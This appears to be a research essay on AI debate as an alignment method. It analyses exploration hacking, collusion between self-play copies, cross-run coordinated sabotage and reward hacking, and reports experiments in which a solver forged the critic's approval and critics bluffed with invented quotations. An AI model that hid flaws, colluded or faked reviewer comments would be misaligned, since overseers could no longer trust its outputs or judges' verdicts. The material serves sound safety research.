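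In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how such a goal could survive training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, and theirs relies on debate training to make a model honest. But training can reinforce only what a model actually does. A model might avoid certain good counterarguments to hide them from humans, and so never receive the rewards that would have trained it to use them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. The safety case needs evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards in this way, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to obtain it reliably.

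Debaters that care only about reward might get it from outside the game. Irving and colleagues imagine that Alice, a very capable debater, hacks the software running the debates so that she and her opponent, Bob, both win forever. They argue that Bob could win the debate by telling the judge what Alice is attempting.

Whether he would expose Alice depends on how much he values later debates. Suppose that exposing her earns him 1 now and 0.5 in each later debate, while staying silent earns him 0 now and 1 in each later debate. Silence then gives him a higher total reward if his discount factor δ is above 2/3. A debater that cares only about the current debate would expose her. The earlier result about repeated games doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every debate remains zero-sum.

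Irving and colleagues are themselves uneasy about relying on Bob. If the system is safe only because the debaters happened to stay honest throughout training, it may not withstand a sudden large attempt at cheating.

Opposed debaters may also pose the same danger to the judge without cooperating. *The “AI Debate” Debate*, a forum post, argues that each debater has a reason to trick the human operator into running code that takes control and settles the debate in that debater's favour, and that an opponent attempting the same thing offers little protection.

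### Judges that a true objection does not move

Even debaters that care about nothing but their reward will raise a flaw only if doing so helps them win. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that competition can't guarantee it will. In their model, two debaters defend opposite answers, and each wants the judge to choose its own. Nothing a debater says directly lowers its reward, a situation economists call cheap talk.

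The judge should give weight to an objection only to the extent that objections are more common when an answer is wrong. Suppose half of Alice's answers are wrong. If Bob objects to 90% of her wrong answers and 10% of her correct ones, an objection raises the probability of an error from 50% to 90%. If he objects to 90% of both, the probability stays at 50%, and the judge may as well ignore him. But if the judge ignores him, Bob gains nothing by being more selective. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, because both sides talk but nobody learns anything from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that in the worst case, a judge does no better with competitive debate than judging alone.

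Chen and colleagues call their result compatible with earlier experiments in which competitive debate helped judges, since it shows only that competition alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. Whether their result applies depends on whether the judge can check anything. In their model, a message affects the judge the same way whether or not it is true. If a debater can point to a line of code that the judge can run, a true objection has an advantage over a false one. Irving and colleagues make a similar point, that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin is never revealed.

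*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a debate design as successful only if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. The requirement covers every equilibrium because training might settle on a bad one, such as a babbling equilibrium.

As an alternative to opposed rewards, Chen and colleagues propose that each debater should aim to give the judge as much new information about the correct answer as possible. Both debaters can then succeed, so the game is no longer zero-sum. They tested this with six pairs of different language models that looked for mistakes in another model's responses. They measured performance with the F2 score, which combines the share of real mistakes a system finds with the share of its reported mistakes that are real, and gives more weight to finding real mistakes. On four of the six pairs, competitive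 debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone. The competing debaters often invented evidence or overstated their confidence. On average, the collaborative version scored higher than the better single model.

This is a serious objection to telling models to win at any cost, but it is weaker evidence against opposed rewards in training. Chen and colleagues prompted their debaters rather than training them, and the pairs were not copies of one model. Their collaborative prompts also asked debaters to check their own claims and state how confident they were, so the shared aim may not explain the whole improvement. The amount of information about the correct answer is also hard to use as a training reward, because calculating it requires knowing that answer.

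A judge can also reason perfectly and still give no credit for a true statement. Kovařík and Carey show this with a type of question that resembles the two coins. Suppose that a light is on if an odd number of three switches are up, and that the judge considers each switch equally likely to be up or down. Each debater may reveal two facts. The light is on, so Alice answers 1, while Bob answers 1/2. Alice reveals two of the switches, but the judge stays at 50% because the third could still be up or down. Bob reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge ends at exactly 1/2, so Bob earns 0.5 and Alice −0.5, even though her answer was correct. Together, the debaters could have revealed all three switches, but Bob gained by leaving the third hidden. Kovařík and Carey prove that answering 1/2 is the only optimal choice in this game.

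An opponent can also make the truth slow to establish in other ways. An honest debater may need a turn for each condition to show that a long list of them all hold, and the opponent only has to avoid helping. A dishonest debater can raise an unlikely problem that takes several turns to explain away, until the judge runs out of patience.

Bob may want to object to a conclusion but be unable to say which step fails. This can happen with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater could find with a realistic amount of computation. Buhl and colleagues explain that in earlier designs, a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw. Their safety case relies on a newer design, prover-estimator debate, in which Alice breaks her argument into smaller claims and Bob assigns a probability to each. Its rewards are meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy, provided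 that small changes in those probabilities don't change the result much.

Experiments with AI judges suggest that a good objection doesn't always help the debater who raises it. In code and logic tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved the judge's decisions only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the critic's opening position, and later rebuttals neither helped nor hurt. If Bob needs several replies to establish a flaw, he may gain little by pursuing it with such a judge.

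### What the reward for winning leaves open

A debater can often win in several ways, and the reward doesn't determine which one it uses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debater that must show a bridge is unsafe. It can do so with accurate evidence selected to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict but also forms a belief about who is to blame, which the debater wasn't asked to establish.

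The paper also analyses a mathematical model of debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other checks them. The reporting side can shift each probability slightly in a chosen direction. Small enough shifts barely change its chance of winning, but over many rounds they can reveal a lot about a hidden fact. No single error is large enough for the opponent to attack. The paper proposes letting the opponent challenge a steady drift over many rounds, which catches more of these shifts but gives the judge more to check.

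The same freedom limits what a judge can infer from an objection that nobody raised. Suppose Alice's program has two serious bugs, either of which is enough for Bob to win. Once he has shown the judge the first, mentioning the second wouldn't change either debater's reward. The constant-sum rule therefore doesn't discourage him from leaving it out, even though a programmer who repaired only the first bug would still have a broken program.

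## What changes when one model plays both sides in training

A model that debates itself wins exactly as much as it loses, so if training rewarded the combined result, it would not encourage the model to expose its own errors. Self-play avoids this by updating each side as if its opponent were a separate, fixed player, even though both sides run on the same weights.

### Why the average reward never changes

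The following derivation is the author's own. Let V(a, b) be Alice's expected reward when she runs on weights a and Bob runs on weights b. The two rewards add up to 1, so Bob expects 1 − V(a, b). In self-play both run on the same weights, θ, and half of the training examples come from each side. The model's average reward is then

½ V(θ, θ) + ½ [1 − V(θ, θ)] = ½.

The average over both roles is one half for any θ, whether the model lies in every debate or refutes every lie. It was still one half in the early runs where Kenton and colleagues saw Bob win on almost every problem.

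No change to the weights can raise this average, so a training method that tried to raise it would learn nothing. Self-play instead asks two separate questions. How would Alice's reward change if only her weights moved slightly? And how would Bob's reward change if only his did? It adds the two answers and moves the shared weights accordingly:

change in θ is proportional to ½ [∂V/∂a − ∂V/∂b], with both slopes taken at a = b = θ.

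The minus sign is there because Bob gains when V falls. The two terms usually don't cancel. The training program gets this result by crediting Alice's text with Alice's reward and Bob's text with Bob's. If it credited both texts with the total, every debate would score 1, and the model would have nothing to learn from.

The earlier two-flaw example, in which exposing the other debater's flaw raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, illustrates this. If a and b are the probabilities that Alice and Bob expose each other's flaw, then V(a, b) = 0.5 + 0.2a − 0.2b, which is 0.5 whenever a = b. But Alice's reward increases with a and Bob's with b, each at a rate of 0.2, so training on either side's reward raises the shared probability. A model that starts out never objecting ends up always objecting, while its average reward stays at 0.5.

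The average reward therefore doesn't show progress, but a developer can measure it by having the new model debate a saved older copy. If the new model exposes 80% of the flaws it notices and the old one exposes 30%, the new model wins 60% of their debates.

Irving and colleagues see it as an advantage of self-play that the opponents are evenly matched. At first, Alice only has to beat an opponent, Bob, who argues at random. As she improves, Bob has to improve too, so the debaters always face a challenge near their own level.

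They suggest that the debaters could read each other's activations, but add that training should treat the activations one debater passes to the other as fixed numbers. Otherwise, an update could teach Alice to adjust her own activations to change what Bob does, when she is supposed to learn how to beat him as he is.

### What the judge's reward leaves uncorrected

The derivation answers the simplest worry about shared weights by showing that the judge's reward doesn't push a model to collude with itself. However similar the two debaters are, one that breaks the silence earns more reward, and training reinforces whatever earned it.

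But training corrects a habit only if dropping it on one side would change the reward. If the judge never understands objections about two programs writing to the same file at once, neither Alice nor Bob gains anything by raising one against the other. The reward gradient is then zero for both, so debate training doesn't teach the model to raise these objections or to leave them out. Whether it raises them depends on other influences on the weights, such as earlier training to be agreeable, a word limit that discourages extra sentences, or chance. Even a weak influence towards silence can be enough to make the model omit them, because the debate reward doesn't counteract it.

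Sharing weights can also keep training from correcting a weakness, because the slopes of the two debaters' rewards can cancel. Suppose the model has a general tendency to trust worked solutions. This makes Alice write more persuasively, which adds 0.1 to her reward, and makes Bob attack less sharply, which takes 0.1 from his. These effects cancel, so training leaves the tendency in place even though Bob is losing debates he could win. If Bob had his own weights, training would remove the tendency from them.

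The model can escape this by learning to trust solutions when it plays Alice and doubt them when it plays Bob. A large language model should learn this easily because its prompt specifies its role. Cancellation is therefore probably a smaller problem than the loss of objections that the judge ignores, because no amount of training on that judge's verdicts would restore them.

### How honest debaters can forget to refute

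A skill can also stop affecting the reward because training has succeeded. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle with three stages:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and along the way they learn to point out flaws.
2. Since neither lies any more, they forget how to point out flaws, or at least how to point out lies.
3. One of them starts lying again, and wins for a while.

Being able to refute lies raises Bob's average reward per debate by the share of debates in which Alice lies, multiplied by the reward he gains from a refutation. If a refutation adds 0.2 to his reward and Alice lies in half of the debates, the skill adds 0.1 per debate. If she lies in one debate out of a thousand, it adds 0.0002, and updates that serve other purposes can then weaken the skill while barely lowering his reward.

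When lying returns, Alice makes a false claim and Bob lets it pass because he no longer knows how to find the flaw. He isn't holding anything back, although the exchange looks like tacit collusion to the judge. Asking Bob alone would make the case look like a shared error, unless the developer also tests a copy saved during the first stage.

The timing matters because the debates may stop when training does. If the developer saves the model during the third stage and then uses only its opening answers, users receive Alice's lies without a critic's response. Buhl and colleagues plan to keep debating and retraining while the model is in use, which would give the critic a chance to recover.

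A common remedy is to keep a pool of older copies and sometimes have the current model debate them. If one debate in ten is against an old copy that lies half the time, Bob meets a lie in at least 5% of his debates. The skill is then worth at least 0.01 per debate, fifty times more than in the example above. But the pool can only keep Bob in practice against lies that earlier copies told, and a future opponent may tell a new one.

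Irving and colleagues say that training against a pool of opponents isn't guaranteed to work and isn't always needed. The first version of AlphaGo, the program that preceded AlphaZero, used a pool, and later versions did not. Go may be an easier case, however, because a Go player has to attack and defend even against a perfect opponent, whereas a debater facing an honest opponent gets no practice at rebutting lies. Irving and colleagues know of no theoretical reason to expect self-play to settle stably on the best play.

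### Copies that expect each other to choose alike

So far the debaters have only done what training reinforced. A more capable model might also reason about its opponent. If Bob knows that Alice shares his weights, he may conclude that she will make the same choice he does.

When one model plays both sides, its best choice can change, as in the following public goods game. Two players each hold 10 tokens and may put any number of them into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally. A player gets back only 0.75 for each token it puts in, so a player that takes the other's choice as given keeps everything, and if both do this, both end up with 10. A player that expects its partner to copy it gives everything, because both then end up with 15 instead of the 10 they would have if both kept everything.

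In a constant-sum debate, the same reasoning gives copies that are certain of choosing alike no reason to collude or to expose each other. Each expects 0.5 whether both keep quiet about the flaws or both point them out.

In practice Bob can't be certain that Alice will make the same choice as him, because the two debaters read different prompts and draw different random numbers. Suppose he gives this probability p. He expects 0.5p + 0.3(1 − p) if he keeps quiet and 0.5p + 0.7(1 − p) if he objects. Objecting is better for every p below 1, so any doubt that Alice will choose as he does is enough to make him object.

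A shared bonus reverses this. If each debater also receives B when neither objects, Bob does at least as well by keeping quiet as by objecting when p is at least 0.4/(0.4 + B). The table compares these copies with ordinary self-play, which updates each side against a fixed opponent. The calculations are the author's own and extend the example of the two flaws.

| Bonus to each debater if neither objects | Behaviour that self-play reinforces | Choice of copies certain that they choose alike | How sure Bob must be before silence pays |
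|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Objecting | Indifferent | Silence never does better |
| 0.1 | Objecting | Silence | 80% |
| 0.3 | Silence if the model starts out objecting less than a third of the time, otherwise objecting | Silence | 57% |

With a bonus of 0.1, each update teaches the model to object, but reasoning about its copy would lead it to stay silent. The average reward is also no longer constant. It falls from 0.6 to 0.5 as the model learns to object, so a developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest average reward would be keeping the one that objects least.

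Copies might also coordinate across separate tasks. Buhl and colleagues want to show that an AI system doing research can't sabotage that research. They argue that effective sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions, and that the system's error rate is too low for it to reach that number before the developer resets it. The calculation assumes that each run is isolated, but they acknowledge that copies might coordinate across runs without exchanging messages, because the copies share the same underlying system. If each run could work out which small part of the sabotage the others would carry out, their errors could add up to effective sabotage.

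Researchers disagree about how much capable AI systems in general would cooperate against the people overseeing them. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can readily prevent such collusion, even in systems far more capable than people. He says collusion is easier among a few similar participants that communicate freely and observe each other's repeated decisions, and harder when participants have opposing roles, especially if a single defector can spoil the plan.

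A debate between copies has some features that Drexler lists as making collusion easier and some that he lists as making it harder. It has only two participants, they are as similar as possible, and each reads everything the other submits. But a single objection from either one ends the collusion, and a model with fixed weights that treats every question afresh has no record of who attacked it last time. Drexler recommends using several different systems to propose answers and several different critics, any one of which might disrupt collusion. His argument therefore supports adding different critics more than relying on two copies to check each other.

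Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence will kill everyone. In it, he argues that people couldn't take part in agreements between systems that far exceed human ability, because people can't reason reliably about the systems' code. If there were twenty such systems with different goals, he expects they would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

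Such an agreement is possible only if every party can gain from it. Two debaters whose only goal is a larger share of a fixed reward have nothing to offer each other, but two that both aim to escape their developer's control can gain by cooperating. Copies would also need less skill to reach an understanding than twenty unlike systems would, since each can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to debate only if training produces debaters with a goal besides winning. If it does, sharing weights makes the problem worse, because it removes the diversity that Drexler relies on.

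### Games in which both players gain

Experiments with simpler programs show what self-play can produce when the players share an interest. Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which all players share one score of at most 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except its own and has to learn about its own from a small number of hints.

Programs that train on Hanabi by playing with themselves develop private codes. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), one player hints that a card is blue, and its partner takes this to mean that it should play its first card from the left. A new partner would take the hint as information about a colour. Researchers call such a code a convention, a term that *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) traces to the philosopher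 David Lewis. In his sense, a convention is a self-sustaining regularity that determines which of several workable options everyone will use.

Such a code can develop without anyone planning it. If one copy happens to give the hint and the other happens to play the right card, both receive more reward, and training reinforces both the hint and the response in the weights they share.

Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, shows how much of a score depends on these codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses it as an easy way to estimate whether a training method could produce agents that work with people. The paper's method, Other-Play, is designed to prevent conventions that rest on an arbitrary choice between equivalent options, such as using blue for a signal when red would work just as well.

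Even agents trained with Other-Play can depend heavily on familiar partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi they averaged 23.98 points when playing with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs, and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. The paper's alternative first trains agents to interpret past moves only by their literal content, which made the drop in score with agents from other training runs much smaller.

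Tiny Hanabi, a much smaller version of the game, shows how the mismatch arises. One player sees a hidden card and can tell the others about it only through its choice of action. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 training runs from different random starting points, using payoffs that allow more than one workable code. The runs settled on different codes, and players from runs with different codes failed to coordinate.

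The payoffs determine whether the players have a choice of code. The original Tiny Hanabi has a single best policy for self-play, which earns the players 10 points together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test for language models that makes the payoffs symmetrical, so two codes earn the same amount. The players can also choose a safe option that requires no code.

Judged debate differs from all these games when the debaters' rewards add up to a constant, because a private code then can't raise both rewards. If a signal from Alice led Bob to drop a winning objection, she would gain exactly what he lost, and training on Bob's side would teach him to ignore the signal. An equilibrium strategy in such a game also earns at least the value of the game against any opponent, even an unfamiliar one, whereas a perfect Hanabi player can fail with a partner that uses another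 code. This guarantee covers only debaters that have reached an equilibrium. It also doesn't rule out a shared code that leaves the judge's verdicts unchanged, such as one for skipping topics the judge wouldn't have understood.

Pricing programs provide a second kind of evidence, even though they don't share weights. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which separate programs set prices in a standard model of competing firms. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action will eventually earn. The programs systematically learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they exchanged no messages and nobody had programmed them to collude.

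Changing the reward can largely prevent this. Idowu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Chica and colleagues, who simulated rival platforms that each serve two groups of customers. The platforms reliably learned to collude, but when the researchers penalized them for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew and almost disappeared at large penalties.

Customers pay for the sellers' joint gain, so the results are weak evidence about a debate in which the two sides' rewards add up to a fixed total. They are still a reason to take shared bonuses and joint penalties seriously, because simple learning programs found joint gains without exchanging any messages. A language model that can reason about its copy has at least one more way to find them.

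### The search for unclaimed reward

Buhl and colleagues propose a way to rule out collusion without knowing what the debaters want. If Bob has noticed a flaw and keeps quiet, some other strategy would earn him more reward. Training normally finds better strategies if it tries them. So if a developer can show that no untried strategy would earn substantially more, Bob can't be hiding many winning objections. The developer doesn't have to define scheming or detect it in the model's reasoning.

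The comparison concerns a debater's whole policy, meaning the way its weights make it act across all debates. Since copies share their weights, the developer has to separate them to check whether one could do better. One test Buhl and colleagues suggest is to freeze Alice's weights and train Bob further. In the example of the two flaws, if both debaters had been keeping quiet, Alice's reward would drop from 0.5 to 0.3 as Bob learned to object. If her reward barely changes, the developer has some evidence that neither debater could have earned much more reward.

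This test is weaker when the debaters are copies, because Bob starts the extra training from the weights they share. If the model may already have been withholding flaws, Bob can keep withholding them during the test. A model that mentions a certain flaw once in a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of mentioning it at least once in a thousand debates. If it engages in exploration hacking and keeps the rate down to one in a million, the chance that it mentions the flaw at all in a hundred thousand debates is only about 10%.

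For this reason, several of their other proposals don't depend on Bob's cooperation. A developer could let a trusted model make many attempts at the same debate and keep the best ones, to estimate how much reward a more thorough search would find. A separate model could learn to predict where further exploration would increase the reward. Researchers could also look inside the network for signs that some further training data would have an unusually large effect on the reward. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a convincing guarantee a major gap in their case, and they expect that providing one will need new techniques of this last kind.

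Even a thorough search helps only if the judge's reward is sound. If the judge is unreliable, more searching may uncover better ways to mislead it. In Buhl and colleagues' plan, a model that simulates human judges decides most debates. They mention that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They would test whether the judge is capable of such deception, but consider it an open question whether these tests will work for very capable judges.

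The argument also depends on ordinary training finding the best policies in a realistic amount of time. Training might settle on a mediocre policy because every small change makes things worse, even though a large change would help. Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that this won't happen. They suspect that deliberate avoidance is the more likely failure, but admit that this is mostly a hunch. They also assume that the model can't manipulate its own training updates, because their case covers only systems slightly more capable than people.

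A shared bonus would make the search fail. With a bonus of 0.3, a debater that breaks a truce earns 0.7 instead of 0.8, so a developer looking for a better policy for Bob alone would find none and conclude that he was playing well. The search also fails when Bob loses no reward by staying silent, so it would not reveal that he had left out the second bug in Alice's program.

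## Experiments with judged debate between copies of one model

Opposed rewards should teach a critic to object, and researchers can now test this on trained models. Early attempts to train models to debate had not made judges much more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first success in their paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued over two possible answers to a reading-comprehension question, and each had an even chance of being assigned the wrong one. Other researchers only prompted models or selected their best arguments, without training them to debate. According to Elasky and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the text, while Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found weak effects or none when the judge could see everything.

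A debater that must defend a particular answer can't agree with its opponent, so experiments with assigned sides leave little room for collusion. Two newer sets of experiments, from 2026, let the critic approve the answer it is checking.

### Training a solver and a critic together

Kenton and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, published their experiment in August 2026. They wanted to know whether a critic can reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. They trained the same Gemini model on competition-style mathematics in three ways:

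1. Alice solves the problem, and the weaker judge decides whether her answer is correct. There is no critic.
2. Alice solves the problem, Bob criticises her solution, and the judge reads both.
3. Alice solves the problem and earns a reward if her answer matches the known correct one.

The third method can't be used for the tasks debate is meant for. It shows roughly how much Alice could have learned from a judge that never made mistakes. In the other two methods, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

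| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge itself solved about 67% of these problems. Debate recovered 45% of the accuracy that Alice lost by learning from a fallible judge. Before rounding, the calculation is (74.74 − 72.63)/(77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11/4.67 ≈ 0.45.

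A gain of two percentage points is small, and a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. It matters more whether the judge's verdicts keep matching the truth as Alice learns. Without a critic, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the judge's reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak through many further training steps.

Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and correct answers that it rejects. The coefficient is

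(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

In an invented example, Alice gets 70 of 100 problems right. At first the judge accepts 63 of her correct answers and 9 of her 30 wrong ones, so her average reward is 0.72 and the coefficient is 0.61. Alice then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Her reward rises to 0.96 and the coefficient falls to 0.20, although she still solves 70 problems.

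In the runs without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. One way Alice convinced the judge was by adding comments in the voice of the judge or of the critic, Bob. The solver prompt mentions Bob as an opponent, and the judge's prompt in these runs stated that he was absent. Alice added such comments in about 90% of cases when training was 30% complete, and in almost all cases by 60%.

In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive after lunch and that the secretary would type it first. She therefore counted only the subsets of letters 1 to 7 that could remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128. She also wrote Bob's approval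 herself, saying that he couldn't find any flaws, and the judge accepted her answer. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or letter 9 might arrive after some of the others are done. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

With a real critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Part of the delay may be due to slower learning, since Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could postpone reward hacking by itself, though it is a less obvious explanation for the higher peak. The accuracy figures come from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run with known answers. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident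 because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Whether the critic learned to approve wrong answers

Bob's default prompt, "Honest Broker", gave him an easy way to collude. It told him to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions, so he could approve a wrong answer and still appear to be following the prompt.

One of the four debate runs used the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt, which instructed Bob to present the strongest evidence against Alice's solution. If he found no flaw, he was to point the judge to the part most worth checking rather than call the solution correct, because he might have missed something.

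Under both prompts, Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, even when he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. This decline is expected under a constant-sum reward, whereas tacit collusion would have made concessions more common.

This doesn't prove that Bob raised every serious flaw he noticed. He had to make a single point in a limited number of words, and he could have chosen a trivial one. Kenton and colleagues also describe his concessions only in general terms and don't separate those to wrong answers from those to correct ones. The judge's stable correlation with the truth is some reassurance, because a critic that increasingly let errors pass would probably have made the judge accept more of them. But the correlation wouldn't reveal objections that Bob had left out from the start or that the judge would have dismissed anyway.

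The published transcripts include both good and bad objections. In one, from 65% of the way through training, Alice looks for the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. She finds a lower limit for their sum and assumes the sum can reach it. Bob replies that at this limit her cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three positive roots. He is right, and the judge rules against Alice. In another, she solves a logarithm problem correctly, and Bob claims she handled a special case inconsistently. The judge works through the algebra and rejects his objection.

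In a third transcript, Bob asks the judge to examine how Alice differentiated a function but doesn't claim that she made a mistake. The Incentive-Aligned prompt recommends this approach when he has found nothing wrong. A judge that knew about this instruction could read such a vague warning as a concession.

Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing collusion when they told both players to mislead the judge. They told Alice to give a wrong answer and make it convincing. They told Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, so he was supposed to defend Alice's wrong answers and attack her correct ones. This version used a weakened judge that had no private reasoning and had to give its verdict in fewer than fifty words.

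At first the players did much of what the prompts asked. Misaligned versions of Bob often missed blatant errors or accepted plainly faulty mathematics. Alice gave wrong answers, though she sometimes revealed her instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she stopped following those instructions and solved the problems properly. Peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without the misleading prompts, but the judge's verdicts were worse because Bob kept inventing errors.

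The rewards can explain why training affected Bob's compliance with the two instructions differently. He lost reward whenever he persuaded the judge to accept a wrong answer from Alice, and gained reward whenever he persuaded it to reject a correct one. The errors he still invented after training served the instruction that was rewarded.

The researchers call this a relatively mild test. A model prompted to collude will sometimes fail to, as Alice did, and training can reinforce those lapses. A model that deliberately avoided the rewarded behaviour would lapse less often, so training would have less to reinforce.

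Training also produced no clear sign of the cycle in which honest debaters forget how to refute lies. Kenton and colleagues saved copies of the model during a run and paired each with copies from slightly earlier and later. Alice kept improving against a fixed Bob until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and their results didn't cycle. All the copies came from one run, so an objection that the model never raised would have been missing from every pairing.

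Another experiment tested how much Bob could learn if he had access to the truth. The researchers kept Alice fixed and trained Bob with two different rewards. He learned to classify her solutions as correct or incorrect with reasonable accuracy when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect this was because the judge was too inconsistent or too stubborn.

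This result complicates any search for withheld objections. If Bob can recognise an error in private but the judge still accepts Alice's answer, Bob may have kept quiet, or objected and failed to persuade the judge. The verdict is the same in both cases, so an experimenter would have to read what Bob wrote to tell them apart.

### Critics that win by misleading the judge

The main problem in these experiments was that the critic, Bob, won too often. Without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of exploitation unless the designer restricts the players.

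To fix this, they set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty proportional to any excess, so the total reward is no longer always constant. For example, if Alice wins six of the eight votes and Bob's overlong critique incurs a hypothetical penalty of 0.05, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.20, for a total of 0.95.

The length penalty does not give the two players a shared reason to keep quiet, because only Bob incurs it and he can avoid it by writing less. But it can suppress an objection that takes many words to explain. If Bob needs 130 words and the limit is 100, he must either accept the penalty or shorten his explanation and risk the judge not understanding it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

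Even within the limit, Bob learned some unhelpful habits. He sometimes argued that a problem was ambiguous, for example because it didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. This rarely won him a majority, but swaying even one of the eight votes was still worth 0.125.

Against the weakened judge, he relied mainly on bluffing. He made up quotations from Alice's solution, falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and wrote in capital letters. The judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched what the standard judge achieved with a single critique. However, she also learned to use capital letters and accusations in her replies.

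In another experiment, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model as solver and critic with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic similarly learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The problems in this experiment were easier, and the model could solve and check most of them before training. Kenton and colleagues believe this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments.

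Preventing collusion is only part of the problem, because a critic that always objects can leave the judge as badly informed as one that never does, as in a babbling equilibrium.

### Whether the critic has to improve

In early tests, Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not train alongside Alice. These runs did no better than training without a critic, and neither did runs in which the debate could end in a draw. The researchers concluded that the critic, Bob, has to train alongside Alice.

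Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, the group had a model such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge then scored the debates. The group did not train any models, but picking the best-scoring solution from several attempts imitates one effect of training, which is to make high-scoring answers more common. Picking the most damaging critique does the same for the critic.

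The main tests used 28 questions from programming, formal proof and visual puzzles. In programming, picking solutions by the judge's score alone raised scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique stopped this. A rebuttal helped further in programming and the puzzles but lowered accuracy in formal proof.

Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques did not measurably change the accuracy of the chosen solutions. This is weak evidence that the critic wasn't withholding many flaws it could detect. Suppose it could detect a decisive flaw but mentioned it in only one out of five attempts. The chance of at least one mention in ten critiques would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If such flaws had been common, selecting the most damaging critique should have exposed many more of them and changed which solutions were chosen.

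Arcadia Alignment doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the sample was small and the estimates grew noisier as the selection became stricter. The questions may also have been too easy for a better critic to matter. To save money, the group turned off the model's private reasoning. As a result, critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, which made the judge suspicious. If the critic never mentioned a flaw in any of its 50 attempts, selecting among them couldn't reveal it.

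The two results may be compatible. Picking the best of several answers doesn't change the model's weights, so the solver can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, as it can in training. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of their training problems, Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next. If the same is true of a fixed critic, Alice could learn how to get past it while Bob had no chance to adapt.

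### Critics that are free to agree

Elasky and colleagues used prompting alone to make one model act as both proposer and critic. Both roles can win, so the rules do not make them opponents. The critic reads the proposed solution and commits to agreeing or disagreeing before either side makes a speech. The two then give simultaneous speeches in each of two rounds, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct.

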